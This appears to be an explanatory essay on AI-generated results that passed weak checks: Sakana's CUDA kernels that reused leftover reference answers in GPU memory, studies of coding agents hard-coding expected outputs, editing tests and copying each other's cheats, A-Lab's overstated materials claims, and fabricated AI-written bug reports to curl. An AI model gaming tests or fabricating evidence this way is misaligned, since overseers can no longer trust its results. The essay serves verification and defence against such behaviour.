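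*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) includes an example from its own preparation. On September 3, 2026, its author was working on the paper with Fable 5, which produced accurate tables from the experiment's result files. In the same answers, the model misdescribed the purpose of one script, wrongly said that the paper lacked a particular test, and based a mock hostile review on a study design it had not checked. Checking the tables alone would not have revealed these errors. The author noticed that the model's account was inconsistent and went back to the source documents.

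## The AI CUDA Engineer: speedups that came from a flaw in the test

A computer can compare the speed of two programs by running and timing both, so claims about speed look easy to check. In February 2025 Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind The AI Scientist, announced a system for writing faster code for AI chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reported the company's claim that common operations ran 10 to 100 times faster than in the standard software. Within a day, outside readers found that some of the fastest programs did little or no work.

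### How the system evolved kernels

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does thousands of calculations at once, and most large AI models run on GPUs. A GPU kernel is a small program that does one piece of that work, such as multiplying two matrices. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) Programmers can write kernels for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, an extension of C and C++, but few people do it well. Most researchers use PyTorch, a library with ready-made kernels, although a kernel written for a particular task can be faster.

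*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sakana's system worked through KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. Each task comes with a reference program in PyTorch. A new kernel must produce the same output, within a small tolerance, and its speedup is the reference program's running time divided by its own.

A language model first translated the reference program into a working kernel. A group of models then proposed four new versions at a time. The test harness ran the versions, rejected any with wrong output, and timed the rest. For the next round, the system prompted the models for a better kernel, showing them up to five correct ones ordered from slowest to fastest. It also kept an archive of successful kernels to use as examples on other tasks.

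The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those tasks and more than 50x on a few. Sakana published about 30,000 kernels and described more than 17,000 of them as verified, meaning they had passed this harness.

With so many attempts, a flaw in the harness matters even if it rarely lets a bad kernel pass. If one kernel in 500 passed without doing its work, about 60 out of 30,000 would pass this way, and they would tend to be the fastest because they skip the work. The system would then give them to the models as examples to improve on.

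### How a kernel passed without computing anything

The false acceptances happened in this order:

1. The harness ran the reference program, which left the correct answer in the GPU's memory.
2. The new kernel's code requested memory for its own output. PyTorch often reuses memory that a program has finished with and doesn't clear it unless asked, so the kernel could get a block that still held the answer.
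3. The kernel did little or no calculation and left the contents of the block alone.
4. The harness read the block, found the right numbers and accepted the kernel. The recorded time was very short because the kernel had done almost nothing.

If the task were to add 1 and 3, the reference program would write 4 to memory. The kernel would then write nothing to that same memory, and the harness would read the leftover 4 as the kernel's answer.

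Comparing an output with a reference answer is normally a strong check, because the reference doesn't depend on the model that wrote the kernel. Here the harness compared the reference answer with itself. An unfinished kernel can be an ordinary bug, and a system that selects for speed will keep it if the harness accepts it, so the result doesn't show that any model meant to cheat.

One test exposed the flaw by running a kernel before the reference program instead of after it. With no answer in memory to reuse, the kernel failed. Another reader tested a kernel with a claimed 150-fold speedup and found it was about three times slower than PyTorch. Lange and colleagues credit a Twitter user, @main_horse, with helping identify the problem.

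Six days before Sakana's announcement, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a warning in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), which described a similar project on the same benchmark. METR had inspected its results by hand and removed one that was "way too fast". It suspected that the kernel had received the memory holding the reference answer. Sakana's revised paper cites METR's work only for its filtering of unsuitable tasks. Lange and colleagues chose to keep such tasks so that they could compare their results with the original benchmark's.

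Sakana apologised within days. In a statement quoted by Halfacree, the company said the exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The revised paper says "a small percentage of cases". The chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that preliminary results put the real gain closer to 10% to 100% (100% is a twofold speedup), according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

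*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own system with Sakana's on 59 tasks, which required filtering Sakana's published kernels. For each task, the researchers started with the fastest kernel marked correct. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and checked the next fastest.

Another AI company, Poolside, was more suspicious of a good result. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, report that one of the company's models improved by 20% over a weekend on a software-engineering test, enough for first place on the leaderboard. Its scores on other tests had not jumped, so the team looked for a hack and soon found one that used the software projects' version history, which was still in the test environments.

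### Correct answers to trivial tasks

Some large speedups remained after the memory flaw was fixed. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of Sakana's system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x. When they excluded the 88 tasks they considered compromised, the average fell to 1.49x.

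Most of the excluded tasks had an inefficient reference program. One task is to multiply a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. This takes only one multiplication per entry of the result, but the reference program does a full matrix multiplication, mostly with zeros. A kernel that skips the zeros is correct and 51 times faster. The speedup is real, but most of it comes from the reference program's inefficiency.

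Other tasks had an answer that never changed. One ends by applying softmax, a function that rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. Each list in this task contains a single number, so the result is always 1, and the time-consuming calculations before that step don't affect it. A kernel that skipped them and wrote in the 1 was more than 120 times faster than the reference program.

The February paper's abstract highlighted speedups of 50 times or more for diagonal matrices and three-dimensional convolutions (an operation common in image processing). The diagonal-matrix task and the two convolution tasks with the largest speedups are among the 88 tasks that Sakana later excluded.

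### Repairing the harness

The researchers who maintain KernelBench have since revised it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* lists four common cheats, shown here with checks that should catch them:

| Cheat | Why it passes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a library function instead of writing a kernel | The output is correct | Search the code for such calls |
| Writing a kernel but never using it | Other code produces the output | Record which kernels run on the GPU |
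| Doing nothing and reusing memory | The memory holds the reference answer | Overwrite the memory first, or run the new kernel first |
| Working outside the timed period | The clock misses some of the work | Wait for all GPU work to finish before stopping the clock |

Overwriting the memory with meaningless values is safer than changing the run order, because if a harness runs several rounds on the same input, the answer from one round may still be in memory during the next.

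Randomised inputs catch kernels that store an answer instead of calculating it, but only if the answer depends on the input. METR therefore removed tasks whose output barely changed when the input did, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence rewrote some of them. The new version can also draw inputs from several distributions, including ones with only positive numbers or more extreme values, because some kernels fail only on unusual data.

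Some of the original tasks were also too small to time properly. One took 0.013 milliseconds, so the fixed delay in starting any kernel could hide the difference between a fast kernel and a slow one. The revised version enlarges such tasks so that most take between 1 and 15 milliseconds.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence considers the problem unsolved. New exploits appear after each fix and are often harder to detect, so it recommends inspecting any high-scoring kernel by hand.

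The incentive to find exploits is large, especially when developers use the harness to train a model. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model on KernelBench tasks with this score for each correct kernel:

score = 0.3 + (reference time / kernel time)

An incorrect kernel scores zero. A genuine kernel that is twice as fast as the reference scores 2.3, while a fake that appears 100 times faster scores 100.3. During the project, models learned to copy the reference program instead of writing a kernel, so the researchers added strict rules to reject such answers. With those rules in place, the trained model's best attempts averaged a speedup of 1.10.

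### Comparing a claim with the hardware's limit

A GPU can do only so many operations per second, which makes some claims impossible however clever the code is. Take the multiplication of two matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Each entry of the result is a sum of 4,096 products, so it takes about 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions. The result has 4,096² entries, which gives a total of

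2 × 4,096³ ≈ 1.37 × 10¹¹ operations

Nvidia's H100, the GPU Sakana used, can do at most about 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit operations per second. At that rate, the task takes at least about 2 milliseconds. If PyTorch takes 3 milliseconds, a kernel that does all of these operations can be at most about 1.5 times faster, so a reader can reject a claimed tenfold speedup without running any code.

The limit depends on the precision of the numbers. With less precise 16-bit numbers and its specialised circuits, the same chip can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which lowers the minimum to about 0.14 milliseconds. A reported time of 0.5 milliseconds could therefore come from an undisclosed switch to lower precision. The GPU also has to move the matrices in and out of memory, which takes at least 0.03 milliseconds in the 16-bit case, and the true minimum is whichever time is longer. The operation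 count assumes the standard method of multiplying matrices. Some other methods need somewhat fewer operations, so a time just under the limit needs checking, but a time far under it is wrong.

This check works even if nobody has thought of the particular cheat, because it uses only the task, the chip and the reported time. But it can't catch a fake speedup that stays within the limit. If a reference program runs at a tenth of the chip's capacity, a false report that a kernel is five times faster would still look possible.

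### Held-out tests

A harness can also hide some of its tests until the work is finished. Code tuned to the visible tests should then do worse on the hidden ones. Lange and colleagues tried their optimised kernels on input sizes the system had not seen. The kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed, but those for a more complex image-recognition component did not.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, from a 2026 ICLR workshop, measured this gap in thousands of runs with three leading models. The agents could see only the public tests, but the researchers also scored the code on held-out ones. In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations, the public score improved but the held-out score did not. The figure was 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems. The share of reward hacking rose with more optimisation, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.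 Asking the agents to criticise their own work cut reward hacking by 17 to 19 percentage points in some KernelBench set-ups, but did not consistently help on ALE-Bench and sometimes backfired.

These percentages count any gain that appears only on the public tests. They may include kernels that actually compute the answer but are fast only for one input size, which is a less serious fault than reading the answer from memory.

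Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EVILGENIE* that held-out tests do not reliably identify cheating. They gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the test files. To detect cheating, they hid 30% of each problem's test cases (up to ten), used language models as judges, and ran software that detected changes to the test files. A person reviewed the suspicious cases.

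Cheating was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded the expected answers on 0.7% of them, Anthropic's Claude Code on 2.1% and Google's Gemini CLI on none, though Gemini once modified a test file. Claude Code also submitted shortcuts on 20.7% of the problems, for example by solving small cases properly and printing 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues classed these shortcuts as misaligned behaviour but not as clear reward hacking.

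The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. One problem's description allows countless pairs of numbers, but its test accepts only (20250126, 1). On these nine problems, the three agents wrote in the expected answers in 44%, 33% and 22% of cases. An agent can hardly pass such a test honestly, so the test encourages cheating as well as failing to detect it.

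On the 145 sound problems, nine submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Four of the nine were honest attempts that were too slow or had missed an unusual case. The hidden tests also missed three of Claude Code's shortcuts, because the visible and hidden cases came from the same poorly chosen set. The language-model judges did better in clear-cut cases, and adding the hidden tests improved detection only slightly. This comparison may overstate how well the judges did, because people mostly reviewed submissions that a judge or another automated check had flagged, so a cheat that every check missed would probably not appear in the results.

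Faulty tests are common outside KernelBench too. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that use the command line. Leading models could hack 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Sakana's system showed its models the fastest accepted kernels, so one false acceptance could influence many later attempts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how readily agents copy cheats from one another. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model.

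Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited special code for the test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round, with each program labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

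In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it (34%) cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. One explanation is that the record showed agents how to cheat, as well as suggesting that cheating was allowed. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so the only example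 of passing code was a cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

The cheating also carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. Most of the difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

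To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

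Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

The results also depended on the model. In 84 cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that the test had accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that in another 2026 study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

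No agent in these experiments could pass the visible tests without cheating, and the agents in *EVILGENIE* also cheated far more on problems like that. The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often agents cheat when the tests are sound. Vaid recommends that systems mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. That would catch many cheats, but possibly not the simplest one here, which is a correct program with one special answer added to satisfy the faulty test. Such a program would pass every hidden test that used a different input.

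## A-Lab: a robotic laboratory's claim of 41 new materials

Anyone with the right GPU can rerun one of Sakana's kernels, but checking a claim to have made a new material is harder because someone has to work out what a powder contains. In November 2023, a team from Berkeley and Google DeepMind said that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab could both make such powders and identify them. The team's paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), reported that A-Lab had made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 it attempted in 17 days.

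Outside chemists soon objected that the compounds were not new and that the X-ray data often did not show what the team said. *Nature* has since corrected the paper. The current version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports 36 compounds out of 57 and no longer claims they are new to science.

### How A-Lab made its powders

The team chose its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted crystal structures. It looked for compounds that should be stable and that the database marked as "theoretical", meaning they were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of known crystals. A program then removed any composition that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes extracted from more than 24,000 papers. Of the 432 compounds left, 146 were predicted to survive in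 air, and from these the team picked 58 whose ingredients it could easily get.

For each target, machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine. Software identified the contents. If the target made up more than half of the powder, A-Lab stopped working on it. Otherwise another algorithm proposed new recipes based on which ingredients had reacted with each other in earlier experiments. A-Lab tried 355 recipes, and by its own count 130 of them produced the target.

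### What an X-ray pattern can show

The atoms in a crystal form regularly spaced layers. X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, where the extra distance travelled is a whole number of wavelengths. Bragg's law gives these angles:

*nλ* = 2*d* sin *θ*

Here *λ* is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers, *n* is a whole number and 2*θ* is the angle by which the crystal deflects the beam. A powder contains grains facing in every direction, so an instrument that sweeps through the angles records a series of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms are in the layers, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

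A-Lab's neural networks compared each measured pattern with simulated patterns for known structures that shared elements with the target. They also compared it with a simulated pattern for the target itself, which the team calculated from the predicted structure. A second program then carried out a Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern that the proposed structures would produce, then adjusts details such as the layer spacing, the grain size and the amount of each compound until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. The usual measure of the remaining mismatch is

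*R* = √( Σ*w*(*y* − *c*)² / Σ*wy*² )

where *y* is the measured intensity at each angle, *c* is the calculated intensity and *w* is a weight that reflects how precise the measurement is.

A low *R* doesn't prove that the structure is right. Two structures can have almost identical patterns, especially if they differ only in the positions of atoms with similar numbers of electrons, such as tin and antimony. A mixture of known compounds can also have the same peaks as a new compound. A structure with more adjustable details will usually fit better, even if it is wrong.

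The formula also treats mismatches of the same size alike. If every point has the same weight, missing a peak of height 5 adds 25 to the upper sum, and so does calculating a height of 95 for a peak of height 100. A chemist would ignore the second mismatch, but the first might mean that the whole structure is wrong.

### Known materials that look like new predictions

Potassium atoms can replace sodium atoms in table salt (sodium chloride) at random and in any proportion, while the overall structure stays the same. Chemists call this compositional disorder, and it is very common in inorganic solids.

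The calculations behind the Materials Project can't easily handle disorder because they need a whole atom in each place, not three quarters of a magnesium atom and one quarter of a nickel atom. The database therefore contains only ordered structures, in which each element has its own fixed places. If chemists know a material only in its disordered form, an ordered version of it can appear in the database as a compound that nobody has made.

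Soon after the A-Lab paper came out, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, wrote on X that it had "very serious problems". Leslie Schoop of Princeton then suggested that they analyse it together, Chemistry World (2024) reports. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) published the analysis as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They digitised the published graphs to recover the X-ray data, then refitted many of the patterns with the same software that A-Lab had used.

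They went through 43 compounds, the 41 that A-Lab claimed plus two that the Berkeley researchers had obtained by treating failed samples by hand. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the powder even by the team's own figures. Among the other 36, Leeman and colleagues found four kinds of problem, and many compounds had more than one:

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 | Example |
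|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits very poorly, often missing strong peaks | 18 | KBaPrWO₆ |
| The structure used for the fit is not the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
| The compound itself is already known | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

The missing evidence of order matters most, because it affects two thirds of the compounds and would remain even if every fit were excellent.

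### An example: magnesium nickel oxide

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same structure as table salt, and they mix in any proportion. The Materials Project predicts an ordered compound, Mg₃NiO₄, with three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom. Layers in which half of the metal atoms are nickel alternate with layers that contain no nickel. If the metal atoms are disordered, nickel makes up on average a quarter of the metal atoms in every layer.

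X-rays can tell these two apart. The ordered pattern of layers repeats about every 4.20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With the usual copper X-ray source, which has a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, Bragg's law predicts a peak where

sin *θ* = 1.54 / (2 × 4.20) ≈ 0.183, so 2*θ* ≈ 21.1°

At that angle, the waves from each layer are exactly out of step with those from the next. If all the layers are the same on average, the waves cancel and there is no peak. In the ordered compound, the layers with nickel scatter more strongly than the layers without it, so the waves don't fully cancel and a peak remains. The measured pattern has no peak at 21.1°.

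The data also show what the powder probably was. The repeat distance is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and about 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in mixtures it changes roughly in proportion to the nickel content. The sample's value was 4.203, which gives a nickel share of

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

This is very close to the intended quarter. The researchers had therefore made a substance with the right composition, but it was a disordered mixture of a kind chemists had studied for decades. In their corrected supplementary information, Szymanski and colleagues list a 1992 study that made such mixtures across most of the possible range. The structure file they supplied for the compound also describes a disordered structure, so they had fitted the data to a different structure from the one predicted.

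A-Lab failed to make Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds made with human help. The researchers succeeded by regrinding and reheating the powder. But A-Lab's own successes have the same problem, and for some it is harder to tell whether the compound is ordered. For MgTi₂NiO₆, order changes only the peak heights, and only slightly. Leeman and colleagues got a good fit with a known disordered compound of the same composition plus 2% nickel oxide. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, order would add a peak at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

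Another five of the claimed compounds contain lead and antimony, and chemists reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. They are related to the pigment Naples yellow. The ancient Egyptians used variants of it, including some that contained tin, as one of A-Lab's five does.

### The conclusion of the critique

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab team had not shown that the lab made any new material. They accepted that it had probably made three of the compounds as predicted, a success rate of 5%, but other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. The evidence was convincing for only one, CaFe₂P₂O₉, which is also a natural mineral. According to the supplementary information, the mineral's description came out after the team had submitted its paper, so the prediction deserves some credit.

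Anyone who claims a new material has to show that it explains the data better than known materials do, and the A-Lab paper had not done so. Leeman and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the ordered compounds being impossible to make, which their critique doesn't show. It also doesn't depend on their own fits being definitive, which they don't claim, since they were working from digitised graphs.

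### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the Berkeley team, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do without human help. This is a fair defence of rough fits in a robotics demonstration, but it doesn't support a claim to have discovered 41 materials.

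Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction (*Author Correction*) in January 2026, according to Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. They first removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which had been in the training data by mistake. A-Lab had counted it as a success, so the total changed from 41 out of 58 to 40 out of 57. They then refitted the X-ray patterns by hand and found that four of the 40 were inconclusive, because known compounds could also explain the data.

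| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Reported as made by A-Lab | 41 | 40 |
| Confirmed by hand | – | 36 |
| Inconclusive | – | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |

The 36 compounds in the critique are a different set from these 36, since they include the two made by hand and leave out the seven that accounted for less than half of their powder.

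The correction also changed "novel" to "inorganic" in the title. Szymanski and colleagues wrote that their claims of novelty had been "subject to misinterpretation", and that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The original paper did define its targets as new to the laboratory, but the same sentence said that 52 of the 58 had no previous reports of synthesis, as far as the team knew. That is hard to read as a statement about training data. A table in the corrected supplementary information cites earlier reports of the same or a closely related compound for 25 of the first 28 targets listed.

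### What is still in dispute

The two groups disagree about what counts as making the target. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version as a success, because calculations can't represent disorder and other researchers who screen predicted materials do the same. Leeman and colleagues say that treating the two as the same material is untenable, since order can change how a solid conducts electricity, responds to a magnet or speeds up a reaction. Szymanski and colleagues' definition seems reasonable for testing whether a robot can find a working recipe, but a success under it doesn't show that the predicted structure exists or that anyone has made something new.

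This difference explains much of the gap between 36 successes and none. In the re-analysis, the researchers checked whether any known compound "other than the target" could explain the peaks. If the target includes its disordered version, and chemists have known that version since the 1980s, a sample can pass this test without being new.

They also disagree about how pure a sample has to be. The re-analysis tested whether the target was needed to explain the pattern, and the corrected paper acknowledges that many samples contain prominent by-products. Leeman and colleagues refitted the original data for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ and found that its disordered version made up only 21% of the powder by weight. Another known compound made up 44%, and much of the rest was unreacted ingredients. By that estimate, the sample contained the right substance but would have failed A-Lab's own 50% rule.

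The new fits are better evidence than the original ones because outside reviewers examined them. The 2024 critique predates the new fits, so it doesn't count against them. But the re-analysis used the same X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues had also asked for measurements of which elements each material contained, which would be a more independent check.

### Why the original check failed

A-Lab relied on its own software to judge whether it had succeeded. The refinement program learned by trial and error, with rewards for lowering *R* and penalties for crashing or taking too many steps. The team trained it on eight X-ray patterns from samples of a single compound, then tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. The training did not reward the program for checking whether a known material would fit just as well.

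The separate check for novelty relied on databases. The Materials Project has no disordered compounds, and the ICSD lacks many of them. Even when the ICSD included the disordered version of a compound, as with MgTi₂NiO₆, the ordered prediction could still be marked "theoretical". The original paper acknowledged that its novelty screening methods were "not exhaustive".

People also had chances to catch the problem. When the automatic fit was poor and the researchers suspected disorder, they refitted the data by hand with a disordered structure and counted the result as a success. They could then have looked up whether anyone had made the disordered material before. Leeman and colleagues found that in most of these cases, the disordered version was already in the ICSD. *Nature*'s reviewers also approved the paper, although Palgrave could see the problems soon after it appeared.

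### What has changed since

Dairaghi reports that the Berkeley group has published a new method for analysing X-ray patterns automatically, which flags ambiguous results for a human expert. This should help with overlapping patterns, but only if the software detects the ambiguity. If the known disordered version is not among the candidates, a good fit to the ordered one may look conclusive. The corrected paper recommends that future laboratories add other instruments, such as electron microscopes and mass spectrometers.

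Expert review will also be hard to sustain. A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, and a new furnace system will track reactions as they happen instead of recording only the result. Leeman and colleagues warned that if people still have to do the analysis, a robotic laboratory may be no faster overall than an ordinary one.

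Some other groups that use AI to predict materials have claimed far fewer new ones. Dairaghi describes how a team led by Joseph Montoya of the Toyota Research Institute screened a long list of possible oxides, chose six to make and reported one new crystal. A group led from Singapore reported two in 2025.

Similar confusion over disorder arose when Microsoft used its MatterGen model to predict a supposedly new compound, TaCr₂O₆, which a laboratory then made in a disordered form. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2026) describes this as another known material mistaken for a new one, and reports that MatterGen's training data already contained it.

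*Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review published in February 2026, repeats A-Lab's original figure of "41 new compounds" from 58 targets. The correction had come out only a month earlier, so the review may have been finished before then.

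## False vulnerability reports sent to the curl project

People who maintain widely used software have less choice about what they check than the chemists who re-examined A-Lab's claims, because any report of a security flaw might be true, and ignoring a real flaw leaves their users exposed. In 2025 the small team behind curl received so many false reports, many written with AI, that it decided to stop paying for reports.

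curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Other software can also build in its code, and the project puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion, in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Daniel Stenberg founded the project and works on it full-time. Seven experienced maintainers, including Stenberg, handled its security reports in 2025, and the others had much less time for curl.

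### What the bounty paid for

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker could exploit, for example to read someone's data. A bug bounty pays outsiders to find vulnerabilities and report them privately, so the developers can release a fix before attackers learn about them. curl's bounty started in April 2019 on HackerOne, a website that runs such programs. It paid about $500 for a low-severity vulnerability and almost $5,000 for a high-severity one.

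Most reports were wrong even before chatbots became common. Of the first 477 reports, up to late 2024, about 15% identified vulnerabilities and 19% identified ordinary bugs. The other 65% identified neither, but the team could usually dismiss those within minutes. In total, the bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000, according to Stenberg's January 2026 blog post, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

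### What the false reports looked like

In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk for developers, Stenberg (2026) analyzed a typical false report. The report attributed the vulnerability to a function that did not exist and described a crash that did not happen. Its evidence included the output of a debugging session that nobody had run, with the contents of the processor's registers.

Other reports presented harmless code as dangerous. By July 2025 Stenberg had published a list of 21 false reports written by AI, two of them about strcpy. This standard function copies text without checking that there is room for it, so a report can sound alarming just by mentioning it. But using strcpy is a flaw only if the text can be too long, and checking that requires reading the surrounding code.

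These reports took longer to dismiss than the old ones because they were long and well written. "The better crap we get, the worse the problem gets," Stenberg had warned on daniel.haxx.se in 2024. Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl, so one false report could use up all their time for the week. The project received eight of these reports in one week of July 2025.

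The share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. AI may not have caused the whole decline, since only about 20% of the reports in the first half of 2025 were recognisably AI-written nonsense, though Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters too.

### Why bans and ridicule did not work

The project asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which relied on them to tell the truth. It also banned people who submitted AI-written nonsense, but they could open new accounts, and others always seemed to take their place. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects their report, though this hardly matters to new users.

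Stenberg also ridiculed offenders in public. Ridicule has little effect on someone using a throwaway account, and it works best on people who know they are doing something wrong, but many of the reporters seemed to believe they were helping. It's FOSS's *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (2026) notes that the reports kept coming after he threatened the bans.

Some people suggested charging a fee for each report and refunding it if the report was good. Stenberg thought this would put off honest researchers, and handling international payments and refunds would have given the team even more work.

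The curl project ended its bug bounty on January 31, 2026, with a notice that such programs give people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. But money can't be the whole explanation, because HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise in reports for Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties. Stenberg did not know why curl was hit harder.

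### The reversal in spring 2026

The project briefly took reports on GitHub, the code-hosting site, then returned to HackerOne in March 2026, still without rewards. The false reports had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos*, an April post on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg wrote that 15% to 16% of reports were now confirmed vulnerabilities, a share equal to or slightly above that before the AI boom. Almost every report involved AI. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when the rate had already more than doubled.

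The improvement lasted. In October, Stenberg (2026) objected in *ignore the slop* to people still calling AI-written reports "slop", because the ones he received were "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy".

Better models are one likely cause. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, an academic test on which language models found under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Anthropic sells such models, but curl's own history is consistent with this improvement. The project received its first accurate AI-assisted report in August 2025, from a Google team. A month later the researcher Joshua Rogers sent in more than 200 suspected problems, mostly found with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath, which led to about 50 fixes. Skilled people could therefore already find real faults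 with AI while the bounty was still open and many false reports were arriving. Better models have probably made this possible for many more people.

Better tools seem to account for more of the change than the end of the bounty does. The bounty ended at about the right time to explain the change, and removing the reward probably kept some false reports away by giving people less reason to invent flaws. But it can't explain why the number of reports doubled or why other projects saw the same trend. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed that they had seen it too.

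### Reproducing a fault as a check

Reports now also tend to come with a reproducer, a small program or set of inputs that triggers the fault. A maintainer runs it on the version of curl named in the report and checks whether curl fails as described. If it does, the fault is real, no matter who or what found it. After writing a fix, the maintainer can run the reproducer again to check whether the fault is gone.

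Trying to reproduce a reported crash is an independent check, because curl's behaviour doesn't depend on how convincing the report is. It also takes far less work than searching the code for the fault. The invented debugging session in Stenberg's example only described a reproduction. If the reporter or the AI tool had tried to reproduce the crash, curl would not have crashed.

Writing a reproducer used to be one of the hardest parts of a report, but Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". An AI tool can therefore test suspected vulnerabilities and discard those it can't reproduce before anyone else sees them. The effect of this testing is hard to separate from that of better models, since a better model also writes better reproducers.

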